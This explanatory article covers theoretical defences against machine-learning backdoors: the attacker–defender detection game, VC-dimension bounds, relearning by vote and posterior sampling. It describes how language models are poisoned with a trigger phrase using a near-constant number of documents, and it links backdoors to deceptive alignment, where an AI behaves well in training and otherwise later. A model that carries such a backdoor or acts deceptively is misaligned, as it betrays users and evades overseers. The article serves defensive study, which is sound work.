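# Learning-based defences against backdoors, and when a defender can win the backdoor game

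## Backdoors and the game between attacker and defender

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that alters the model's output on a small set of inputs, called triggers, and almost nowhere else. The attacker knows the triggers or how to produce them. The model's users do not, and they have little reason to suspect the model because it behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Learning-based defences try to detect or remove the triggers by learning from the suspect model (for instance by training a fresh model on its outputs) or from the process that trained it. Most work on backdoors has been empirical, with one group proposing a defence and another breaking it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) instead used a game between an attacker and a defender to study when a defender is bound to succeed and when no defender can.

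In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. Snoogle delivers an accurate classifier, but a slight alteration to any application, say in the least significant bits of the requested amount, makes it approve the loan. Snoogle can then sell the alteration to customers. The original function, f, is the classifier that honest training would have produced, and the backdoored function, f*, is the one that Snoogle delivers. A trigger is any application on which f and f* disagree.

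The bank will test what it bought, but an accuracy test is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Suppose that one ordinary application in a million happens to contain the trigger. A test on 10,000 past applications then has about a one per cent chance of including a trigger, and even then the bank would probably see only one odd decision among 10,000.

Inserting a backdoor into a language model also takes little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a fixed number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase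 and otherwise wrote normally. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

### Checking the model or checking the input

Static detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without seeing a suspect input. The bank would do this once, before using the classifier. Runtime detection means deciding whether a given input is a trigger for a given model. The bank would do this for each application that arrives.

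How well a defender can do at either task depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the defender can only choose inputs and observe the model's outputs, while white-box access gives them the model's full description, which for a neural network means its architecture and all its weights. Here both terms describe the defender's access, but elsewhere in the backdoor literature they often describe the attacker's. White-box access is the usual assumption, and Christiano and colleagues make it too. Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the people who check a model for backdoors are mostly its owners or auditors, who can inspect weights, activations and gradients before deployment.

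Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient static test can find, even with white-box access to the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore built their game around runtime detection, which is easier in one respect. A static test has to establish that nothing is wrong anywhere in an enormous space of inputs, while a runtime test has to judge the model at only one input, which is the trigger itself if an attack is under way.

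Monitoring in production can catch a backdoor that earlier checks miss because it fires only on rare inputs. The monitor flags the input but doesn't repair the model, which is enough for many purposes. If the bank sends every flagged application to a human clerk, for example, Snoogle gains nothing from the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues add the condition that the attacker can modify the model only once. They need it because adding a monitor amounts to a later modification by the defender, and an attacker who could return might tamper with the monitor too.

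Engineers already build detectors of this sort. *TMT* (2026) describes one for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The defender has recordings of trusted runs and can read the policy's internal representations, but has no example of a trigger and no clean copy of the policy. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after a trigger appears while limiting the share of harmless runs with any false alarms. The defender in the formal game is in a similar position, with no clean copy or known trigger, but is worse off in one way, as the rules will show.

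### The moves of the game

The players first fix a function class, the set of functions from which both f and f* must come. The class might contain every function that a network of a given architecture can compute with some choice of weights. Inputs are strings of n bits and outputs are 0 or 1. The game then proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
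2. Chance draws one input x* from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker, having seen x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from the class.
4. On the toss of a fair coin, the defender receives either (f, x), where x is a fresh draw from D, or (f*, x*), and must answer "accept" or "reject".

The attacker's choice in the third move has to meet two conditions, which together make f* "ε-valid":

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

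The disagreement rate ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the two functions may differ. If D is uniform over a million loan applications and ε is one in 100,000, then f* may differ from f on at most ten applications, and x* must be one of them. The defender wins by accepting (f, x) or by rejecting (f*, x*), and also wins outright if f* breaks either condition.

In the bank example, Snoogle starts with an honest classifier. One applicant is then chosen at random, and Snoogle must rebuild the classifier to misclassify that applicant while treating nearly everyone else as before.

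The defender sees the full description of the function, the input, the function's output on that input, and the values of ε and of the error the defender is allowed. The defender also gets as many random draws from D as there is time to use, each labelled by the function under suspicion. If that function is f*, up to a fraction ε of the labels differ from those f would give. This defender is worse off than the one in *TMT*, whose recordings are known to be free of triggers. A defender who can run the function could compute the labels without help, so the examples are useful mainly because they show what ordinary inputs look like.

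Christiano and colleagues call a class "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, regardless of which D and f the attacker picks and how well the attacker chooses f* for each trigger. A defender can win half the time by tossing a coin or accepting everything, so the interesting range of confidence is from one half to one.

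This confidence limits both the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed triggers. The coin in the fourth move is fair, so the defender's overall chance of losing is the average of these two rates. If that average is at most δ, neither rate can exceed 2δ. With δ at one per cent, the bank would wrongly flag at most two ordinary applications in a hundred. The limit on false alarms holds for every function in the class, including f*, so it also covers ordinary applications that pass through a backdoored classifier, even though the game never includes that combination.

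*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's companion piece to the paper, suggests applying the game's 0-or-1 outputs to a modern model by reading the model's output one bit at a time. For real-valued outputs, the paper offers a natural replacement for ε-validity: the expected squared difference between f and f* stays below ε, and the two differ by at least 1 at the trigger.

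The attacker in the game is in most respects very strong. Real attackers can often only add bad examples to a training set, and Kaneko points out that such an attacker never chooses the function directly. The game's attacker chooses the backdoored function, and also chooses the original function f and the distribution. ARC defends these last two powers as worst-case assumptions, because even if nobody is trying to choose a bad f, there may be little that one can safely assume about it. The attacker's one great weakness is that it must use whatever trigger it is given.

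### Measuring a function class

The game restricts functions to a class because the defender could otherwise do no better than guess. Suppose the class contained every function on 20-bit inputs. The attacker could choose f by tossing a coin for each input, and obtain f* by reversing the value at x*. Both functions would then be uniformly random, so the defender could not tell them apart and would win half the time. How well a defender can do depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d.

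A class "shatters" a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. One example is the class of functions that output 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it. Given two points, an interval can cover both, neither, or either one alone, so the class shatters the pair. No interval can cover the outer two of three points without also covering the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. Kearns and Vazirani work through this case in their textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, and also show that the dimension is 3 for half-planes and 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. One shattered set of size d is enough to show that the dimension is at least d, even if the class doesn't shatter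 other sets of that size.

Neural networks have very large VC dimensions. ARC estimates them at about the number of parameters, which is a fair rule of thumb but low for deep networks. For networks with piecewise linear units and realistic depths, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives a VC dimension that grows as the product of the number of weights, the number of layers, and the logarithm of the number of weights.

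VC dimension matters because it governs how many examples a learner needs. The standard account of learning here is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner sees random inputs labelled by an unknown function from a known class. It must produce a function that errs on only a small share of new inputs from the same distribution (approximately correct), in all but a small share of attempts (probably), since a random sample can be unrepresentative. The guarantee must hold for every distribution and every function in the class. PAC learning is efficient if its running time is also polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length and of the accuracy and confidence demanded.

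A simple example is the class of indicators, functions that each output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Its VC dimension is 1, because it can give any one point either label but can never label two points 1. To learn an indicator, the learner draws 300 labelled examples. If one has the label 1, that example identifies the function exactly. If none does, the learner answers 0 on every input, which is wrong only at the input labelled 1. Its error rate then exceeds 1% only if that input has more than a 1% chance of appearing on each draw. In that case, the chance that all 300 draws miss it is below 5%.

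For a general class, *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the class's VC dimension, d, and that in the worst case no learner can manage with substantially fewer. This is because every labelling of a shattered set is possible, so the labels a learner has seen give no information about the rest. For rectangles, the Oxford lecture notes *Computational Learning Theory* show that halving the permitted error at most doubles the number of examples required. These results count only examples, and a class that needs few of them may still require an impractical amount of computation.

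### Why chance picks the trigger, and when

If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the defender could not win in general. The attacker would find two functions that agree almost everywhere, call one f and the other f*, and present an input on which they disagree. The defender could not tell which function was the original, because the attacker could just as well have swapped the names. Some rule must break this symmetry, so the game draws the trigger x* at random.

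The draw of x* must also come after the attacker has committed to f. Christiano and colleagues show this with the class of indicators. Suppose inputs have 20 bits, so there are 1,048,576 of them, D is uniform, and the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker takes f to be the indicator of x*, draws a second input at random, and takes f* to be the indicator of that second input. (If the two inputs coincide, the attacker makes f the indicator of some other random input.) The two functions disagree on exactly two inputs, including x*, so f* is valid for any ε of at least 2/1,048,576.

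In both the clean and the backdoored case, the defender receives the indicator of a random input, along with an unrelated random input. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no strategy wins more than half the time, however much computing time it has. Yet the class has VC dimension 1, and 300 examples were enough to learn it. The attacker has cheated by working backwards, since f had the peculiarity at x* from the start and f* only removes it.

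The same class, with the same distribution and disagreement rate, is easy to defend under the real rules, which differ only in that the attacker commits to f before x* is drawn at random. The attacker's f is the indicator of some input a. Unless x* equals a, f outputs 0 at x*, so f* must output 1 there, and the only function in the class that does so is the indicator of x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input and accept otherwise. This strategy fails only if the fresh draw equals a in the clean case, or if x* equals a in the backdoored case. Each has a chance of one in 1,048,576, so the defender wins all but about one game in a million.

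Fixing f first would not help if the attacker could still choose the trigger. If f were the indicator of a random input a, the attacker would name a as the trigger and deliver the indicator of another random input. The defender's chance of winning would again be within a millionth of one half.

Much depends on the assumption that the trigger is random, and it does not fit every attack. Snoogle's paying customers submit profiles that Snoogle designed, not ones chosen at random. The assumption also fits only loosely the problem that led ARC to study backdoors, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act otherwise later. ARC presents the random trigger as a simple stand-in for whatever really separates an original function from a backdoored one. It accepts that any such restriction may prove unrealistic, since an attacker under no restriction would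 always win.

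## The case that relearning the function exposes the trigger

If the bank knew what the honest classifier f would decide on a suspect application, it could compare that with the decision from Snoogle's classifier and flag the application as a trigger if the two differed. The bank has no copy of f, but it can try to rebuild enough of f for this one comparison. It labels a batch of ordinary applications with Snoogle's classifier, trains a new classifier on them, and runs the new classifier on the suspect application. Snoogle's classifier disagrees with f on at most a share ε of ordinary applications, so a small batch will probably contain none of those disagreements. In that case, the new classifier learns only from labels that f would also have given, so it cannot pick up the backdoor.

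The view that such relearning is all a defender needs has a theorem behind it. Christiano and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 4.1, that with unlimited computing time the best confidence a defender can reach for a class of VC dimension d is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

The one half comes from tossing a coin. Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that stays between two fixed multiples of dε once d is large, and the proof gives multiples of about 1/2 and 15. Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε = o(1/d), meaning that dε shrinks to zero. Suppose that d grows as n² for inputs of n bits. If the attacker is limited to a disagreement rate of 1/n³, the defender wins almost every game once n is large. With a limit of 1/n², the attacker's chance of winning does not shrink to zero as n grows.

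The winning strategy needs only black-box access, because it uses just the function's labels on random inputs and on the suspect input, plus knowledge of the class. It needs no clean data and no hint about the trigger, and it works even though the attacker knows the strategy in advance. The attack that sets the upper limit works against every strategy, including those that use the full list of weights. So for a defender with unlimited time, reading the weights can cut the worst-case chance of losing by a factor of at most about 30.

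### From labels to a verdict

Write f′ for the function that the defender receives and x′ for the input that comes with it. The defender then does the following.

1. Draw m − 1 inputs from D, each with the label that f′ gives it.
2. Predict a label for x′ from these examples alone.
3. Repeat the first two steps with fresh samples until there are r predictions.
4. Answer "reject" if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and "accept" otherwise.

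The first two steps amount to distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a given one, and the vote is a form of ensembling. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) had already used such votes against poisoned training data in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, and Christiano and colleagues adapted their proof to the backdoor game.

The defender must choose the sample size carefully. The backdoored function f* belongs to the same class as f and fits its own labels perfectly, so a defender who draws enough of them will learn f*, including the trigger. Suppose that ε is one in a million and that the attacker makes f* differ from f on the full fraction ε of inputs. Ten million draws would then contain about ten of those inputs, and a good learner would fit them too. A sample of 200,000 has only an 18 per cent chance of containing even one, but a smaller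 sample also makes predictions about f less accurate. The defender can keep each sample small enough that most contain none of those inputs, and rely on the vote to outweigh the samples that do.

According to Christiano and colleagues, the strategy works because the attacker has to pick a very "strange" f* when ε is small compared with 1/d. For example, in the class of intervals, f might output 1 only on a very short interval of the number line. Once x* has been drawn at random, the attacker can move that interval to cover x*. The resulting f* is still in the class and disagrees with f almost nowhere. But anyone who saw a modest number of its labels would see only 0s and would predict 0 at x*, where f* outputs 1. Relearning regularises f* by replacing it with a more ordinary member of the class that agrees with it nearly everywhere. Other kinds of regularisation also work, and Christiano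 and colleagues analyse one that gives the same bound up to a logarithmic factor.

### Predicting one label from the others

The second step needs a method that predicts the label of one new input from m − 1 labelled examples, but the method doesn't have to produce a whole function. Its error rate is the chance of a wrong prediction, averaged over the random sample and the random new input. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used a structure called the one-inclusion graph to devise a method whose error rate is at most d/m for every distribution and every function in the class.

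To build the graph, the defender combines the m − 1 sampled inputs with the suspect input to get m points. The vertices are the strings of m labels that functions in the class produce on these points, and two vertices share an edge if they differ at exactly one point. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) defines the graph this way, as a subgraph of the m-dimensional hypercube. For example, intervals on three points produce every string except 1, 0, 1. Leaving out that vertex removes three of the cube's twelve edges, so the graph has nine.

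The defender knows every label except the one at x′. If only one string in the graph fits the known labels, the prediction is certain to be right. Otherwise two strings fit, one with a 0 at x′ and one with a 1, and an edge joins them. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) describes how the predictor chooses between them. It gives every edge a direction before seeing any labels, then predicts the label at x′ in the string the edge points to.

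Let v be the true string, the one that the function produces on the m points. If the predictor had to guess the label at one point from all the others, it would be wrong exactly when v has an edge in that point's direction and the edge points away from v. The number of points at which it would be wrong is therefore the number of edges leaving v, called its out-degree. All m points are independent draws from D, so each is equally likely to be the new input, a symmetry that *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) states as its "leave-one-out" fact. The error rate is then at most the largest out-degree in the graph divided by m.

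The last step is to direct the edges so that no out-degree exceeds d. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a one-inclusion graph has at most d times as many edges as vertices, an inequality that *On density of subgraphs of halved cubes* (2017) calls fundamental. The inequality also holds for every part of the graph, because a subset of the strings cannot shatter more points than the whole set does. Suppose each vertex has d slots, and each edge must take a slot at one of its two ends. Any collection of edges touches enough vertices to have a slot for every edge in it, so by Hall's marriage theorem all the edges can be placed at once. If each edge leaves the vertex where it has its slot, no vertex has more than d outgoing edges. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) then bounds the error rate in one line, since the share of wrong guesses is at most the out-degree over m, which is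 at most d/m.

The class of indicators still has VC dimension 1 when the all-zero function is added. In the graph for this larger class, the all-zero string is joined to m strings that each contain a single 1. There are no other edges, since two strings with their 1s in different places differ at two points. If every edge points to the all-zero string, the predictor answers 0 whenever all the sampled labels are 0. When the true function outputs 1 at one of the m points, the prediction fails only if that point is the one left out, which happens one time in m.

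*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that the bound is optimal to within a factor that tends to 1, so no other prediction method can do much better in general. A simpler method is to pick any function in the class that fits the sample. The standard bound on its error is slightly worse, of order (d/m) log(m/d), and the logarithm would carry over into the defender's chance of losing.

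### Counting the wrong votes

Suppose first that the defender holds the clean pair (f, x). Every label comes from f and x is a fresh draw from D, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, and the expected share of wrong votes is also at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. More than half the votes are therefore wrong with probability at most 2d/m, which bounds the false-alarm rate.

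Extra votes do not improve this figure, because all r votes concern the same x, and some inputs are hard to predict from almost any sample. For example, the honest loan classifier might make a rare exception for one kind of applicant, which small batches will nearly always miss. The votes on such an input will be wrong together. Markov's inequality still applies because it does not require the votes to be independent.

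Now suppose that the defender holds (f*, x*). A vote can go wrong in two ways.

- The sample contains an input on which f and f* disagree, so at least one label is not the one f would give.
- The predictor would have misjudged f(x*) even with f's own labels on the whole sample.

The defender loses only if at least half of the votes are wrong. In that case, at least a quarter of all votes must have failed in the first way, or at least a quarter in the second.

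The second kind of failure depends on f, on x* and on which inputs the sample contains, but not on f*. The attacker committed to f before x* was drawn at random from D, so the error rate of d/m applies to x* as it does to any other input drawn from D. By Markov's inequality, a quarter or more of the votes fail in this way with probability at most 4d/m. The proof needs a random trigger at this step, because an attacker who could pick x* would pick one of the hard inputs. The theorem gives no assurance for triggers that aren't random.

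The first kind of failure is where the attacker's choice of f* matters. The proof simply concedes every sample that contains a disagreement, however cleverly the attacker placed it. Each draw lands on a disagreement with probability at most ε, so a sample of m − 1 draws contains one with probability at most (m − 1)ε. Christiano and colleagues take m to be the whole number just above 1/(5ε), that is, with

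1/(5ε) < m ≤ 1/(5ε) + 1.

Then (m − 1)ε is at most 1/5. The samples are independent of one another once f, x* and f* are fixed, so taking many votes does help here. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of r independent yes-or-no events exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²r). The expected fraction of samples containing a disagreement is at most 1/5, so it must be exceeded by at least 1/20 for the actual fraction to reach 1/4. The probability of this is at most exp(−r/200), which the defender can make as small as desired by increasing r.

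The defender's overall chance of losing is at most the average of the two bounds, (2d/m + 4d/m)/2 = 3d/m, plus a term that vanishes as r grows. Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), 3d/m is less than 15dε. The defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε.

The vote makes the bound on the defender's chance of losing shrink faster as dε tends to zero, but a single prediction is already enough for confidence tending to 1. A defender who made one prediction and stopped would lose with probability at most d/m in the clean case and at most d/m + (m − 1)ε in the backdoored one. The average of these bounds is smallest when m is about √(2d/ε), where it is about √(2dε). With dε at one in 1,000, the bound on the chance of losing is 4.5 per cent for a single prediction and 1.5 per cent for the vote. With dε at one in 100,000, the figures are 0.45 and 0.015 per cent.

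Fresh samples also protect the defender from an unlucky draw. The bound d/m applies to the error averaged over samples, so the error on some samples can be much larger. For many classes, including intervals and half-planes, Aden-Ali and colleagues construct versions of the one-inclusion predictor that meet this bound up to a constant factor but fail badly on a small share of samples. Their simplest case uses functions that output 1 on at most one of 2n inputs. For at least one sample in every 2n + 1, the predictor is wrong on half of all inputs. A bank that relearned its classifier once and checked every later application against the result might rely on such a sample permanently. In the vote, a bad sample affects only one of the r predictions.

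### An attack that limits every defender

The other half of the theorem is an attack that uses only the definition of VC dimension. The attacker takes a set S of d inputs that the class shatters and singles out one of them, s. The distribution D gives probability ε to each of the other d − 1 inputs (or 1/(d − 1), if that is smaller) and the remaining probability to s. For f, the attacker picks a function that outputs 0 at s and the result of a coin toss at each of the other inputs in S. The class contains such a function for every outcome of the tosses because it shatters S.

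The input x* is then drawn at random. If x* is one of the d − 1 rare inputs, the attacker chooses f* to be the function that agrees with f everywhere in S except at x*. This f* is valid because it differs from f on a single input, which has probability at most ε. If x* is s, the attacker sets f* = f, which is not valid, and so forfeits the backdoored case.

On the rare inputs, f and f* are equally random, as they are for the class of all functions, so the defender cannot tell them apart by studying the function or its weights, or by relearning it. The defender's best strategy is to accept at s, which always wins, and guess elsewhere. The rare inputs have total probability p = min((d − 1)ε, 1), so the defender wins with probability at most 1 − p/2, which is 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 when (d − 1)ε ≤ 1.

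The game requires the attacker to commit to one f, and here f is random. But the attacker knows the defender's strategy, so it can commit to whichever of the 2^(d−1) lists that strategy handles worst. The defender does no better against that list than on average over all of them.

In the bank example, the attack requires that nearly everybody submits the same application, a few hundred other applications turn up very rarely, and the honest classifier decides the rare ones without any pattern. These conditions need not hold for a real loan classifier. The theorem covers the worst distribution and the worst original function that a class allows, so a defender who faces a particular f and D may do much better than the theorem's limit.

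### A class of dimension 1,000

A linear classifier that compares a weighted sum of 999 features with a threshold has a VC dimension of 1,000. For that dimension, the table shows the confidence each argument guarantees and the highest confidence any defender can reach against the shattered-set attack. "None" means the argument guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

| Disagreement rate ε | Guaranteed by the vote, 1 − 15dε | Guaranteed by one prediction, about 1 − √(2dε) | Limit set by the attack, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 |
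|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.99985 | 0.9955 | 0.999995 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.9995 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.85 | 0.859 | 0.995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | none | 0.553 | 0.950 |
| 10⁻³ | none | none | 0.5005 |

At ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has 200,000 examples and the predictor's error rate is at most 0.5 per cent. With 2,000 votes, the Hoeffding term exp(−r/200) is negligible, at less than 0.00005. The bank would wrongly flag at most about 1 per cent of ordinary applications and miss at most about 2 per cent of triggers, for a confidence of 0.985. The best possible confidence is between that and about 0.9995. The bank would need 400 million labelled applications for each one it checked. If Snoogle used its whole allowance, the backdoor would affect about 400 of these on average, but spread across 2,000 samples they would spoil fewer than one vote in five.

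At ε = 10⁻⁴ the vote guarantees nothing, because 15dε is 1.5. To keep most samples clean, the defender must limit each to 2,000 examples. That is only twice the VC dimension, so the predictor's error bound is about one half and its votes may be no better than guesses. But the attack only limits the defender to about 0.95, and some of the gap comes from slack in the proof. The bound for a single prediction, with a sample of about 4,500, still guarantees 0.553 at this disagreement rate. The true value lies somewhere between 0.553 and 0.95, and Hanneke and colleagues likewise leave open a large gap between the constants in their own bounds. At ε = 10⁻³, where dε reaches 1, the attack reduces every defender to almost exactly chance.

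The theorem requires a much smaller ε for neural networks. The vote's guarantee is better than a coin toss only when ε is below 1/(30d). The smallest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned has 600 million parameters. If its VC dimension d were equal to that number, which is probably too low, the guarantee would begin only when f and f* differed on fewer than one input in 18 billion. An attacker who wants a trigger phrase to work in many different texts may well need the functions to differ on more inputs than that. Relearning might still work on such a model, because the functions that training produces may be far more regular than the worst ones the architecture allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

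### The cost of the predictor

The strategy also takes an enormous amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues note that the one-inclusion predictor runs in exponential time, because it has to search through possible ways to direct the edges of its graph. In the example with d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the graph covers 200,001 points, and a class of that dimension can produce more than 10^2300 different label strings on them, each of which is a vertex. The defender would need a new graph for every vote. However, the proof works with any method that predicts well from a small enough sample, and some function classes have one that runs in polynomial time.

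## Cheaper versions of relearning

If the function class has a fast learner, the defender can use it in place of the exponential-time predictor, and the voting strategy runs in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a second defence, which keeps the suspect function and samples another function close to it instead of learning one from scratch. They hope this defence will need less computation than the first on real models.

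### Defence in polynomial time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Here n is the number of bits in an input. They also assume that every function in the class has a description of polynomial length, since otherwise the defender could not read it in polynomial time.

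The ceiling on ε restricts the attacker. Without it, hardly any class would qualify, because the shattered-set attack limits every defender to a confidence of about 1 − dε/2, however much computing time the defender has. To lose at most one game in 100, a defender therefore needs ε below about 1/(50d).

An inverse polynomial is a natural ceiling for ε, because d is at most polynomial here. Descriptions of R bits specify at most 2^R functions, and shattering d points takes at least 2^d functions, so d is at most R. With unlimited time, the vote reaches confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is at most δ/(15R), which is an inverse polynomial. A class with short descriptions can therefore fail only because of the time limit.

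### A fast learner in place of the predictor

Corollary 5.2 of the paper states that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the vote and changes only how the defender makes each prediction.

The defender sets both the PAC learner's permitted error rate and its permitted chance of exceeding that rate to δ/12. The defender then runs the learner on a fresh sample and applies the learned function to the suspect input. With clean labels, this prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/6, because the learned function exceeds the permitted error rate with probability at most δ/12, and otherwise errs with probability at most δ/12.

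This δ/6 replaces d/m in the earlier count of wrong votes. The false-alarm rate is at most twice δ/6, or δ/3. The rate of missed triggers is at most four times δ/6, or 2δ/3, plus the Hoeffding term exp(−r/200) for samples that contain a disagreement. The average of these two bounds is δ/2 + exp(−r/200)/2. If the number of votes r is the smallest whole number above 200 ln(1/δ), the exponential is less than δ, so the defender loses with probability below δ.

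The samples must still be small enough to miss the disagreements most of the time. At these settings the learner draws M examples, where M is polynomial in n and 1/δ by the definition of efficient learning. The Hoeffding step works as long as Mε is at most 1/5, so 5M can serve as the polynomial p. The defender can still use M examples when ε is far smaller, because disagreements are then even rarer. If it tied the sample size to 1/ε, as the unlimited defender does, it would need exponential time against an attacker with ε = 2⁻ⁿ.

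The corollary covers rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, which are a simple class. Suppose a bank approves exactly those applicants whose income and requested amount fall inside some rectangle. The learner outputs the smallest rectangle that contains every approved applicant in its sample. By the usual analysis, (4/a) log(4/b) examples are enough for error rate a, except with probability b. When δ is one per cent, a and b are both 1/1,200, so each vote takes about 40,700 examples. The defender needs 922 votes, or about 37.5 million labels in all, and ε must be below about one in 203,000.

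A direct argument gives a much better bound for this class. When one of m random applicants is left out, the smallest rectangle changes only if that applicant alone fixed one of its four sides. So when each applicant is left out in turn, the learner misjudges at most four of the m. Its error rate is thus at most 4/m, which equals d/m because rectangles have VC dimension 4. This fast learner matches the bound for the exponential predictor, and the vote has its full guarantee of 1 − 60ε, apart from the Hoeffding term. An ε of one in 6,000 now brings 60ε down to one per cent. The corollary required an ε about 34 times smaller only because it relied on the general definition of PAC learning.

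The approach also covers linear classifiers. Finding weights that reproduce every label in a sample is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, and the resulting classifier satisfies the bound of order (d/m) log(m/d) that holds for any function that fits the sample.

Christiano and colleagues extend the learning-based defence to polynomial-size decision trees on uniformly random inputs. A decision tree tests one input bit at each branch and ends in a leaf labelled 0 or 1. As far as they know, nobody has settled whether such trees are efficiently learnable from random examples alone, but there is a fast learner that can request labels for inputs it chooses. A defender can answer those queries because it has the full description of the suspect tree. Each of the standard learner's queries is individually uniform, so the chance that a given query lands on a disagreement is still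 at most ε.

The converse of the corollary is false, since some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The corollary also doesn't cover neural networks in general, because they can imitate polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, which have no efficient PAC learner under a standard cryptographic assumption. In practice, engineers train networks by gradient descent, which often works but lacks a PAC learner's worst-case guarantee. ARC mentions it as the kind of approximation that needs less computation and could replace an optimal learner. Even so, a defender who followed the proof exactly to get a one per cent chance of losing would train 922 networks for each suspect input.

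### Sampling a function close to the suspect one

Relearning discards the suspect function f′ and keeps only some of its labels. But the defender also knows that f′, whether clean or backdoored, differs from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. Functions close to f′ are therefore also close to f, and most of them need not share a peculiarity that the attacker added at one input. Christiano and colleagues compare using these functions to squinting at f′. Their Appendix A, which develops an earlier version by Dmitry Vaintrob, turns the idea into a test.

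Write |h − g| for the share of inputs, drawn from D, on which h and g disagree. The defender fixes a prior P, which is a probability distribution over the class chosen without looking at f′, and a whole number m. The Boltzmann posterior centred on a function g then gives each function h in the class a probability

Q_g(h) ∝ P(h) · exp(−m|h − g|).

The name comes from physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Here distance from g replaces energy, and m acts as an inverse temperature, so a larger m keeps the draws nearer to g. The parameter m also corresponds roughly to a number of examples, because the chance that h and g agree on m random inputs is (1 − |h − g|)^m, which is close to exp(−m|h − g|) when the distance is small.

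The defender draws one function h from the posterior centred on f′, accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′), and rejects otherwise. As with relearning, the verdict is right whenever h(x′) = f(x′).

For example, let D be uniform on 20-bit inputs and let the prior weight all 1,048,576 indicators equally. If ε is 2/1,048,576, the least that the attacker needs, and m = 1/ε, every other indicator lies at distance ε from f′ and has exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, of the weight of f′. There are more than a million others, so h is almost certainly one of them. At the trigger, f* outputs 1 and h outputs 0, so the defender rejects. On nearly every other input, both output 0 and the defender accepts.

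### Why the backdoor barely shifts the sample

In the backdoored case, the defender uses the posterior centred on f*, whereas the trustworthy posterior would be centred on f. The proof bounds how far apart the two can be.

By the triangle inequality, |h − f*| and |h − f| differ by at most ε for every h. Replacing f by f* therefore multiplies the weight exp(−m|h − f|) by at most exp(mε). To turn weights into probabilities, the defender divides by their total over the class. Each weight in the total shrinks by a factor of at most exp(mε), so the total does too. Together the two changes give

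Q_f*(h) ≤ exp(2mε) · Q_f(h) for every h.

Summing both sides over all functions h that are wrong at x*, meaning h(x*) ≠ f(x*), shows that a draw centred on f* is wrong there with probability at most exp(2mε) times that of a draw centred on f. This holds for any f* the attacker chooses after seeing x*.

The random trigger comes in at the last step. The posterior centred on f depends on nothing that happened after the attacker committed to f. Averaged over a random x*, the chance that a draw from it is wrong at x* is simply its average distance from f. The defender's chance of losing is therefore at most

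exp(2mε) · E|h − f|, with h drawn from Q_f.

A single draw from the Boltzmann posterior does better here than a single relearned prediction, whose chance of losing was bounded by about √(2dε). The earlier proof counted every sample that contained a disagreement as a loss, whereas here the attacker can only multiply a chance of error that was already small. The defender can set m as high as 1/ε, which makes the multiplying factor exp(2), about 7.4.

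### How close the draws should be

A larger m makes the draws more faithful to f but raises the stability factor exp(2mε). With a suitable prior, Christiano and colleagues show that the average distance from f is of order (d/m) log(m/d) when m is at least 2d. They set m = 1/ε, which gives the defender a confidence of

1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))) for ε ≤ 1/(2d).

This is the same bound as for the vote except for the logarithm, which is about 7 when dε is one in 1,000 and 11.5 when it is one in 100,000. The proof leaves the constant in front unspecified.

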